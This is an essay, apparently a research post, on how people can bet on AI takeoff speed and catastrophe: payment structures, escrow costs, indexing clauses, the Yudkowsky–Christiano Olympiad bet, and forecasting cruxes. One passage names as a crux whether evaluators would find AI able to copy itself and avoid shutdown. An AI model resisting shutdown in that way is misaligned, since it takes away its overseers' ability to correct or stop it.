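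Grilo did this calculation before sending his money. He assumed that shares would have earned him 5% a year after inflation, or about 20% over the period. Colbourn had promised to double the money, so to do as well as shares, Grilo needed to expect at least 60% of the repayment. He expected about 90%, based on what he knew of Colbourn and his finances.

Jones made the same allowance in 2012. He suggested that a pessimist might promise $2 in 12 years for each $1 received if the contract had collateral, and perhaps $4 if it didn't. These repayments amount to annual interest of about 6% and 12%. The higher rate makes sense if an unsecured promise is about half as likely to be kept as a secured one. Jones thought the barrier to getting rich by betting on doom was the pessimist's own trustworthiness.

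A sincere pessimist is an especially risky borrower. Someone who expects the world to end by 2030 has little reason to keep savings for 2031, and someone trying to prevent the end may think it right to spend the repayment on prevention. Colbourn rejected this reasoning, saying that destroying shared trust for short-term gain was the attitude that had created the danger.

The usual protection against default is escrow, in which a neutral party holds the money. In an advance-payment bet, though, a pessimist who sets the repayment aside gains nothing from being paid early. If Ben has to repay Carla $300 in 13 years and his deposit earns 3% a year, he must deposit $204 today. He receives only $100 from her now, so he has $104 less to spend before the end than if he hadn't bet.

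Collateral that Ben can keep using is more promising. If he pledges his house, he can live in it until 2039 and spend Carla's $100 as well. Colbourn was willing to pledge a rental property in Manchester, but he had heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract. A judge might treat such a deal as gambling, or as a mortgage that broke the rules on lending, and in many places it is hard to force the sale of someone's home. Colbourn and Grilo relied on Colbourn's reputation instead. Both payments were donations, which helped because Grilo had more trust in someone with an altruistic motive.

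### What locked-up stakes cost

Both sides of a growth bet could put their stakes in escrow without defeating its purpose, because nobody is paid at the start, but they would lose the returns on that money. At 5% a year after inflation, $100 becomes $265 in 20 years. If Karnofsky and Caplan had put their combined $6,000 in an escrow account that only kept pace with inflation, they would have given up about $9,900 in growth, more than either could win.

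Long Bets, a service run by the Long Now Foundation, does hold the stakes. Gwern, in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, described its rules in 2017. Both sides put up the same amount, at least $200 each, and the winnings go to the winner's chosen charity. The money sits in a cautious investment fund, and the foundation keeps half the growth. Gwern guessed that this left about 3% a year for the bettors when shares might return 7%. On those figures, a bettor whose probability of winning is p does better than by simply investing the money for charity if:

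2p × 1.03^T > 1.07^T

The required confidence is 54% for a two-year bet, 73% for ten years and 99% for eighteen. For longer bets, even someone certain to win would raise more for charity by not betting.

Over long periods, the foundation's share can leave even the winner with less money than if they hadn't bet. jefftk, in *Long Term Bets*, considers an even bet lasting 30 years, with 2% inflation and a 4% real return. If the foundation takes half the return every year, two stakes of $100 grow to about $490, while a single $100 invested outside the bet would have grown to about $590. In exchange, the bettors get a trusted holder for the stakes and someone to resolve disputes. Bettors can do better by investing the stakes themselves. The most famous bet on the site, Warren Buffett's $1 million wager that an index fund would beat a group of hedge funds, used government bonds and later shares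 in his company, Berkshire Hathaway.

None of this suits a bet on takeoff very well. Requiring equal stakes excludes the 4:1 odds that Barnett and MacAskill got, and a charity that gets its money only after the result is no use to Ben.

### What a dollar is worth after a boom

The richer people are, the less they benefit from another dollar. In the formula for interest rates, σ measures how quickly that benefit falls as wealth grows. If σ is 1, the benefit is inversely proportional to wealth, so if everyone is four times as rich when Karnofsky wins, each dollar is worth a quarter as much to him as it is now. If σ is 2, the benefit is inversely proportional to the square of wealth, and each dollar is worth a sixteenth as much.

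| Output per person when the bet pays | An event that would produce it | Value of a dollar, σ = 1 | Value of a dollar, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 times today's | One year of 15% growth | 87 cents | 76 cents |
| 1.46 times | Four years of 10% growth | 68 cents | 47 cents |
| 4 times | Karnofsky's target | 25 cents | 6 cents |
| 16 times | Four doublings | 6 cents | Less than half a cent |

This changes the odds a bettor should accept. Karnofsky stakes $1,000 to win $5,000, so he breaks even at a 17% chance of winning. But if he loses after 20 years of 3% growth, people will be 1.8 times as rich and the $1,000 will feel like about $550 does now. If he wins because of a boom, the $5,000 will feel like $1,250. His break-even chance is then $550/($550 + $1,250), or 31%. If σ is 2, it is about 50%, so the 5:1 bet is close to even for someone who cares only about what the money will buy him.

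The calculation assumes that everyone shares equally in the boom, but Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models an unequal one. In that model, automation shifts income from workers to whoever controls the AI systems, and each household's share of those systems depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Money held at that moment would be extremely valuable, so people would compete to accumulate it beforehand. Anna's winnings might then be worth a lot to her if she received them near the start of the boom, which is another argument for a bet that pays after one fast year.

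### The clauses compared

The people who have signed bets tried to protect the value of their winnings in different ways.

| Agreement | Amount rises with | Who gets the money | If a party dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Sanders | A stock-index fund | The winner | No published rule |
| Barnett and Caplan | A stock index | The winner | The bet lapses |
| Karnofsky and Caplan | Consumer prices | The winner, within three months | The stakes lapse, but a backup judge names a winner |
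| August 2026 bet | Consumer prices | The winner, except that MacAskill's winnings go to charity | No rule |
| Caplan's bets with Yudkowsky and Colbourn | Consumer prices | Caplan | Heirs take over the claim and the debt |
| Grilo and Colbourn | Consumer prices | Grilo or a group he names | Colbourn's heirs owe the money |

Indexing a $5,000 payout to inflation ensures that it will still buy what $5,000 buys today. Without indexing, 3% annual inflation would cut the value of a fixed sum by 45% in 20 years. But indexing doesn't help if the winner has become too rich to care about the money.

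Linking the payment to a stock index goes further. According to Bet On It, Caplan agreed to this because $2,000 in ordinary dollars would be trivial in 2043 if Barnett was right. If shares return 5% a year after inflation until then, the $2,000 will be worth about $5,200 in 2023 money. The clause also removes the cost of locking money up, because Caplan can buy the shares now and hand them over if he loses. It is less clear how well the clause protects Barnett in a boom. In their later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow and colleagues show that fast growth could lower share prices as well as raise them, since higher interest rates make distant profits less valuable. New companies outside the index might also earn most of the profits.

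Payment to charity helps when the winner will be rich but the cause will still need money. If MacAskill wins the August bet, Moll gives the $40,000 to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks. But a year of 15% growth might come after Kokotajlo's point of no return, the last moment when such a charity could make a difference, and the donation would then be worth less than cash.

The August bettors chose not to use escrow. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* calls their agreement an honor commitment backed by reputation. At a 5% real return, this saves them about $129,000 of growth on the $300,000 at stake over the life of the bet. Trust is also easier to justify here than in an advance-payment bet, because Moll and Ho would have to pay during a boom, when they would probably be richer, and neither has a reason to spend down his savings before then.

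It is reasonable to cancel a growth bet if one of the bettors dies, because both sides lose the chance to win. Cancelling an advance-payment bet would favor the pessimist, whose estate could keep the money. Caplan therefore agreed that death would cancel his bet with Karnofsky, but that his bets with Yudkowsky and Colbourn would pass to the heirs.

### Paying a takeoff bet in advance

The bets with Yudkowsky and Colbourn concern only survival, so Anna and Carla would take the same side of them. To bet on takeoff itself, Anna could pay Ben $100 at the start of 2027, and he would pay her a sum worth more than that after inflation if several years of very fast growth came before 2040. If catastrophe came first, or growth never became that fast, he would keep the $100.

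An earlier bet used advance payment for an event short of the end of the world. A commenter on Caplan's 2017 post reported paying Yudkowsky $10 in 2008. In return, Yudkowsky owes $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates unaligned superintelligent AI and the world is not destroyed. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky would expect to break even if he thought there was a 1% chance of both happening.

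Anna gives fast growth a 60% chance, so at 3% interest she needs a repayment above $245. Ben gives it 10%, so he could promise up to about $1,470 and still expect to gain. The loan objection is weaker here, because a bank loan must be repaid whether or not growth is fast, while Ben repays Anna only if it is.

But advance payment removes the distortion only if Ben can't borrow elsewhere. If he can borrow $100 at 6%, he expects to repay $64 on average, so Anna's money is cheaper only if she asks for less than $640. That limit depends on how likely he thinks growth is if the world survives, which is 10/(10 + 20), or one in three. He would need the same distorted probability in an ordinary bet with a 2039 deadline.

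At $400, both still gain. Anna expects to receive $240, against $147 from investing her money, and Ben expects to pay $40 instead of the $64 a bank loan would cost him. The repayment should be due as soon as the figures show enough growth, and it should rise with a stock index so that it still matters to Anna when she receives it. She also has to believe that Ben will have $400 during the boom, after living for years as if the end were near. Paying Ben in yearly premiums would reduce that risk, because she could stop if he went bankrupt, but he would have received less money if the catastrophe came early.

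## Betting on earlier events instead

A growth bet can take years to settle, which may be too late for someone who expects a sudden catastrophe. Anna and Ben could instead bet on an event that will be decided soon and treat the result as evidence about takeoff. They would need an event to which they give clearly different probabilities because they disagree about takeoff.

Anna might win a bet on chip prices from Ben every year because she knows more about chips, which wouldn't show whether takeoff will be gradual. A more informative bet would be on an event that has a 50% chance of happening by 2028 if the gradual view is right and a 10% chance if the abrupt view is right. An observer who starts out giving each view a 50% chance should put the gradual view at 83% if the event happens and at 36% if it doesn't. If the event's chances were 50% and 45%, the observer would move only to 53% or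 48%.

Yudkowsky and Christiano failed to find a direct bet on takeoff, but they did find one early event on which their numbers differed.

### The Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for high-school students, who have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each. In November 2021 Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be able to win a gold medal by the end of 2025. Christiano, who had competed in 2008, at first thought a gold medal by then was totally out of reach. He raised his estimate to 8% after looking up past problems and medal thresholds, and published both predictions in February 2022 (Christiano, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*).

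He went as high as 8% because a contestant can sometimes win gold by solving only four problems, and AI would have four contests in which it might get lucky. Some kinds of problem, including much of geometry, also suit machines. He thought AI was much less likely to solve hard problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. He gave it only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem in any of the four contests. His rule usually treated problem 6 as the hardest. Yudkowsky never gave a probability for that outcome, so they didn't bet on it.

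The stakes were bits of credibility. Whoever gave the actual result the higher probability gains the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities.

| Result | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 8% | 16% | log₂(16/8) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky |
| No gold | 92% | 84% | log₂(92/84) = 0.13 bits to Christiano |

A gold would double Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's, while no gold would raise Christiano's by only about 10%. A commenter worked out a rough equivalent in play money, in which both start with 1,000 and Christiano stakes 333 against Yudkowsky's 37. A gold would then leave Yudkowsky with 1,333 and Christiano with 667.

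By their own probabilities, Christiano expected to gain about 0.04 bits from the bet and Yudkowsky about 0.05, so each would need 20 or more independent bets like this to expect to gain one bit. Christiano wished they had a bigger portfolio of bets.

He also encouraged Yudkowsky to publish a higher probability if he believed one. At one in three, Yudkowsky would have earned 2.1 bits from a gold, but Christiano would have earned 0.46 bits instead of 0.13 if there was no gold. Yudkowsky stayed at 16%.

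Another commenter thought doubling Yudkowsky's weight would be far too much and suggested raising it by about 5%, since neither man had put much effort into the question. Christiano largely agreed. The bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, which is only weak evidence about whose model of AI is right.

### A dispute about wording

The two men had described slightly different events. Christiano's prediction was about an AI built before the contest, while Yudkowsky's was about whether the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. An AI that was finished in October 2025 and solved that July's problems would satisfy only Yudkowsky's version.

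The difference mattered to traders on Manifold, a prediction market that mostly uses play money. Its market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, would resolve to yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Early in 2025, traders argued whether a new model could win by solving the 2024 problems. Christiano told them he would count only the 2025 contest.

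Christiano later posted a much longer statement of how he would judge the result. The software and computers had to exist before the contest, and the developers had to have already chosen which system to use, so they could not run a hundred systems and report the best one. The AI had to keep to the human time limits and would get no partial credit. If an attempt came within a week of the contest, he would give the developers the benefit of the doubt about later adjustments.

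Christiano would have given 10% instead of 8% to a version that allowed attempts at the 2025 problems until the end of the year. Under that version, Yudkowsky's 16% would have earned him log₂(16/10), or 0.68 bits, for a gold. Christiano said it wouldn't be crazy for Yudkowsky to claim victory that way, but that they would not have been predicting the same event.

OpenAI announced its International Mathematical Olympiad result on July 19, 2025, and Google DeepMind announced its own two days later. Both solved the same five problems and got the same score, as Willison noted in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025). Neither solved problem 6, and their 35 points out of 42 were exactly the threshold for gold. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), by Zvi Mowshowitz, the Olympiad's president confirmed Google's score, while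 OpenAI had three former medalists grade its proofs.

The Manifold price was above 80% earlier in the year, fell to 45% by July, and jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. A commenter under Christiano's original post reported that the market resolved to yes, with Christiano confirming the result. Both systems had attempted the problems within days of the contest, so Yudkowsky won on either wording.

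Bettors fared worse in markets that worded the same feat differently. Manifold canceled a version of the market with cash prizes because its criteria weren't good enough. Traders exchanged about $1 million in shares of *AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025*, a Polymarket contract that relied on the websites of two AI mathematics challenges. In the last recorded trades, they paid 99.9 cents for a share worth $1 if the answer was no. Another Manifold market, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal*, resolved to no because the winning systems weren't yet available to the public.

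| What had to happen | Outcome |
|---|---|
| An AI built before the contest scores a gold | Yes |
| An AI open to the public before the contest scores a gold | No |
| One of two named challenge websites shows that an AI has won | Almost certainly no, according to traders |
| An AI solves the hardest problem | No |

Anna and Ben would therefore have to decide whether they are betting on what AI can do or on what the public can use. A company may keep its best system private for months, and OpenAI said it would do so with this one. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* explicitly allowed closed systems and named Mowshowitz to settle any dispute.

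### What the gold showed about takeoff

Christiano had written down in advance how he would update if an AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard (abrupt) takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. The first change doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3. The second multiplies them by 2.3, from 3:7 to 1:1. By his numbers, a gold would be slightly stronger evidence for a hard takeoff than for transformative AI by 2040.

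He reasoned that a gold medal would suggest that social factors and engineering effort limit takeoff more than slow, smooth scaling does. But he thought the bet would provide little evidence about his main disagreements with Yudkowsky. Machine theorem proving had hardly any trend to extrapolate. Developers had invested little in it, so a surprise there wouldn't show that progress jumps in crowded fields. It also had little economic value, so the bet couldn't test whether companies would invest heavily in useful AI before the end.

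Christiano said he would change his mind less if AI won gold in only some of the four years and without solving the hardest problems. That is what happened, so even by his own standard, moving from 30% to 50% would be too large a change.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) gives another reason for caution. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems on a scale where 50 is "brutal". He rated the five problems that AI solved at 25 or below, and problem 6 at 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had so many problems at 25 or below. Google had announced in May that its system had solved a problem rated 30, and an earlier Google system had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Epoch AI concluded that the gold showed better reliability but no clearly new ability.

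The method was more surprising than the score. Christiano had mainly worried that a traditional theorem prover would get lucky with an easy set of problems. OpenAI and Google instead used language models that wrote proofs in ordinary language, and OpenAI's researchers described theirs as a general reasoning model. If the same techniques improve AI at many other tasks, people should expect powerful AI sooner.

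They have less reason to expect an abrupt takeoff. Google's AI scored 28 points in 2024, with more time than human contestants get, and 35 points a year later within the time limit. Someone with the gradual view could have predicted those steps and been wrong only about when they would come. Yudkowsky deserves some credit for the date, but Anna has little reason to switch to Ben's side.

### Choosing questions because people disagree

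Two people talking may miss a better question. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute searched for one systematically, though it was studying the risk of an AI catastrophe, not the speed of takeoff. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics. Nine of the skeptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions.

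The participants spent eight weeks reading, debating online and talking in pairs. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. They looked for cruxes, which are questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds the most. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The participants made quick forecasts on 33 and spent around an hour each on the four most promising. For each question, they estimated both the chance that the answer would be yes and the chance of catastrophe by 2100 if it was.

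In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. A typical pair of opponents gave probabilities of catastrophe that were 22.7 percentage points apart. They could expect the answer to narrow that gap to 21.48 points, a reduction of only about 5%, when each possible answer is weighted by how likely they thought it was.

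The debate changed the groups' estimates little. The skeptics' median probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of those who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the public and political reaction to GPT-4, not to the skeptics' arguments. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap between the groups, because each could summarize the other's arguments well.

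Rosenberg and colleagues suggest several reasons why the questions did so poorly. Events before 2030 may reveal little about the rest of the century. Skeptics also can't consistently expect to raise their estimates much, because someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can expect at most a 10% chance of later raising that to 1%. Finally, the two groups cared about different questions, with the worried participants likely to learn most from progress in making AI safe, and the skeptics from new lethal technologies or AI systems that sought power in harmful ways.

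Near-term economic effects were not strong cruxes, which suggests that a few years of growth figures won't settle the argument about risk. The same figures could still be good evidence about takeoff, because someone can expect rapid growth without expecting catastrophe. The study also measured each question separately. A set of questions might explain much more than any single question, though probably less than the sum of what each explains alone, since surprises in AI tend to occur together.

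In a related 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win its first Olympiad gold in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. The experts were closer, but both groups were years too late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate across 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and that both underestimated AI progress. An observer couldn't tell from these results which group to trust about the longer term.

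### Betting on protective policies

Simon Lermen, an AI safety researcher, proposes choosing an event based on when the bet would pay rather than on what the event would reveal. People who fear an AI catastrophe could bet that governments will adopt policies that make survival more likely, such as a US moratorium on new data centers or an agreement with China on the most advanced AI. They win if the policy passes, in which case they expect to live long enough to spend the money. If it fails, they lose money they expected to have little time to use. Their opponents only need to doubt that the policy will pass and don't need a view on whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

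Suppose Ben gives a moratorium a 10% chance of passing. He thinks he has a 75% chance of surviving if it passes and 25% if it doesn't, which gives the 30% overall chance he started with. A contract that pays $1 if the moratorium passes costs 10 cents, which matches his estimate. If money matters to him only when he survives, he still expects to gain 4.5 cents by buying it (0.1 × 0.75 × 90 cents − 0.9 × 0.25 × 10 cents), and he would pay up to 25 cents.

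The main reply is that money for safety work may do the most good when policy is middling, such as after a weak law passes or a strong one narrowly fails. If governments adopt excellent policies, most of the danger is over, and if they do nothing, safety work may be hopeless. A bettor would have to know which of these situations the policy would create before choosing a side.

Lermen's argument is stronger for money that people spend on themselves, which is mainly what he had in mind. A donor's money may do more good if the policy fails. If Ben gives his winnings to safety work, and a dollar does three times as much good when the moratorium fails as when it passes, he should pay less than 4 cents for the contract. At 10 cents he should bet against the policy he wants. Even to selfish bettors, money might matter less after a success if safe and very capable AI makes most goods abundant.

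These bets also distort the market's forecast. A group of people like Ben could push the price from 10 cents toward 25 even though none of them thinks the moratorium is more than 10% likely. Other traders could profit by selling to them, which would pull the price back, but in a small market they might not bother. A legislator who read the price as a forecast would then overestimate the chance of a moratorium. A large bet on a moratorium also gives whoever takes the other side a reason to lobby against it, and it ties up money that could have supported the campaign.

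Anna and Ben could easily agree on the chance of a moratorium while disagreeing completely about takeoff, so an observer couldn't use the result of a bet on a moratorium to judge which of them was right. Lermen's bets are a way for worried people to move money into the futures where they can use it.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

By late 2026, how much AI speeds up its own development had become a candidate for such a bet, one much closer to the cause of takeoff. METR's estimate of a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic surprised even the AI Futures Project, whose most aggressive model had given it less than a 4% chance. Under the Olympiad scoring, a rival who had given it 20% would gain more than log₂(20/4), or 2.3 bits, over that model.

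A simple formula shows why the two sides could expect this number to behave differently. If AI makes a share s of research work k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is:

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | If AI is 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 |
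| 100% | 10 | 100 |

A company that automated half of its research would at most double its pace, because people would still do the other half at the old speed. But if AI is 100 times as fast as people, automating the last tenth of the work raises the speed-up from 9 times to 100 times. Ben thinks AI could take over that last tenth almost at once. Anna expects this to happen gradually over several years, while companies use the same AI to transform the rest of the economy.

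Anna and Ben both expect the speed-up to become large, so a bet on it alone would mostly test when it comes. They could instead bet on whether AI will make research at a leading company five times as fast before US output grows by 5% in a calendar year. If neither happens by the end of 2032, they return the stakes. Suppose Anna gives the speed-up a 30% chance of coming first, and Ben 80%, if either happens by then. At even odds, Anna expects to gain 40 cents for each dollar staked and Ben 60 cents, if the bet pays out.

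An observer would also learn more from the result than from the Olympiad. If the speed-up came first, the evidence would favor Ben's view by log₂(80/30), or 1.4 bits, and if growth came first, it would favor Anna's by log₂(70/20), or 1.8 bits. Ben could collect while the economy still looked normal, and Anna wouldn't have to concede that the end was near. He might not have long to use the money, though, if research was already moving five times as fast and still accelerating. He would collect sooner with a threshold of three times, but reaching it would be weaker evidence for his view.

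The main weakness of betting on a research speed-up is that it is hard to measure. No statistics office publishes figures on it. To estimate it, somebody has to work out how fast a company would have progressed without AI, and separate AI's contribution from that of extra chips and staff. Much of the data belongs to the companies, which might exaggerate the speed-up to impress investors or play it down to avoid regulation. Faster coding is also easy to mistake for faster research.

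A threshold well above the current estimate gives some protection against error. If the estimates could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 either way, a true speed-up of two might be estimated at three, but not at five. Anna and Ben should name the company, the years that count as its normal pace and the evaluator whose estimate decides the bet. They should also require two estimates above five, made a few months apart, before anyone pays.
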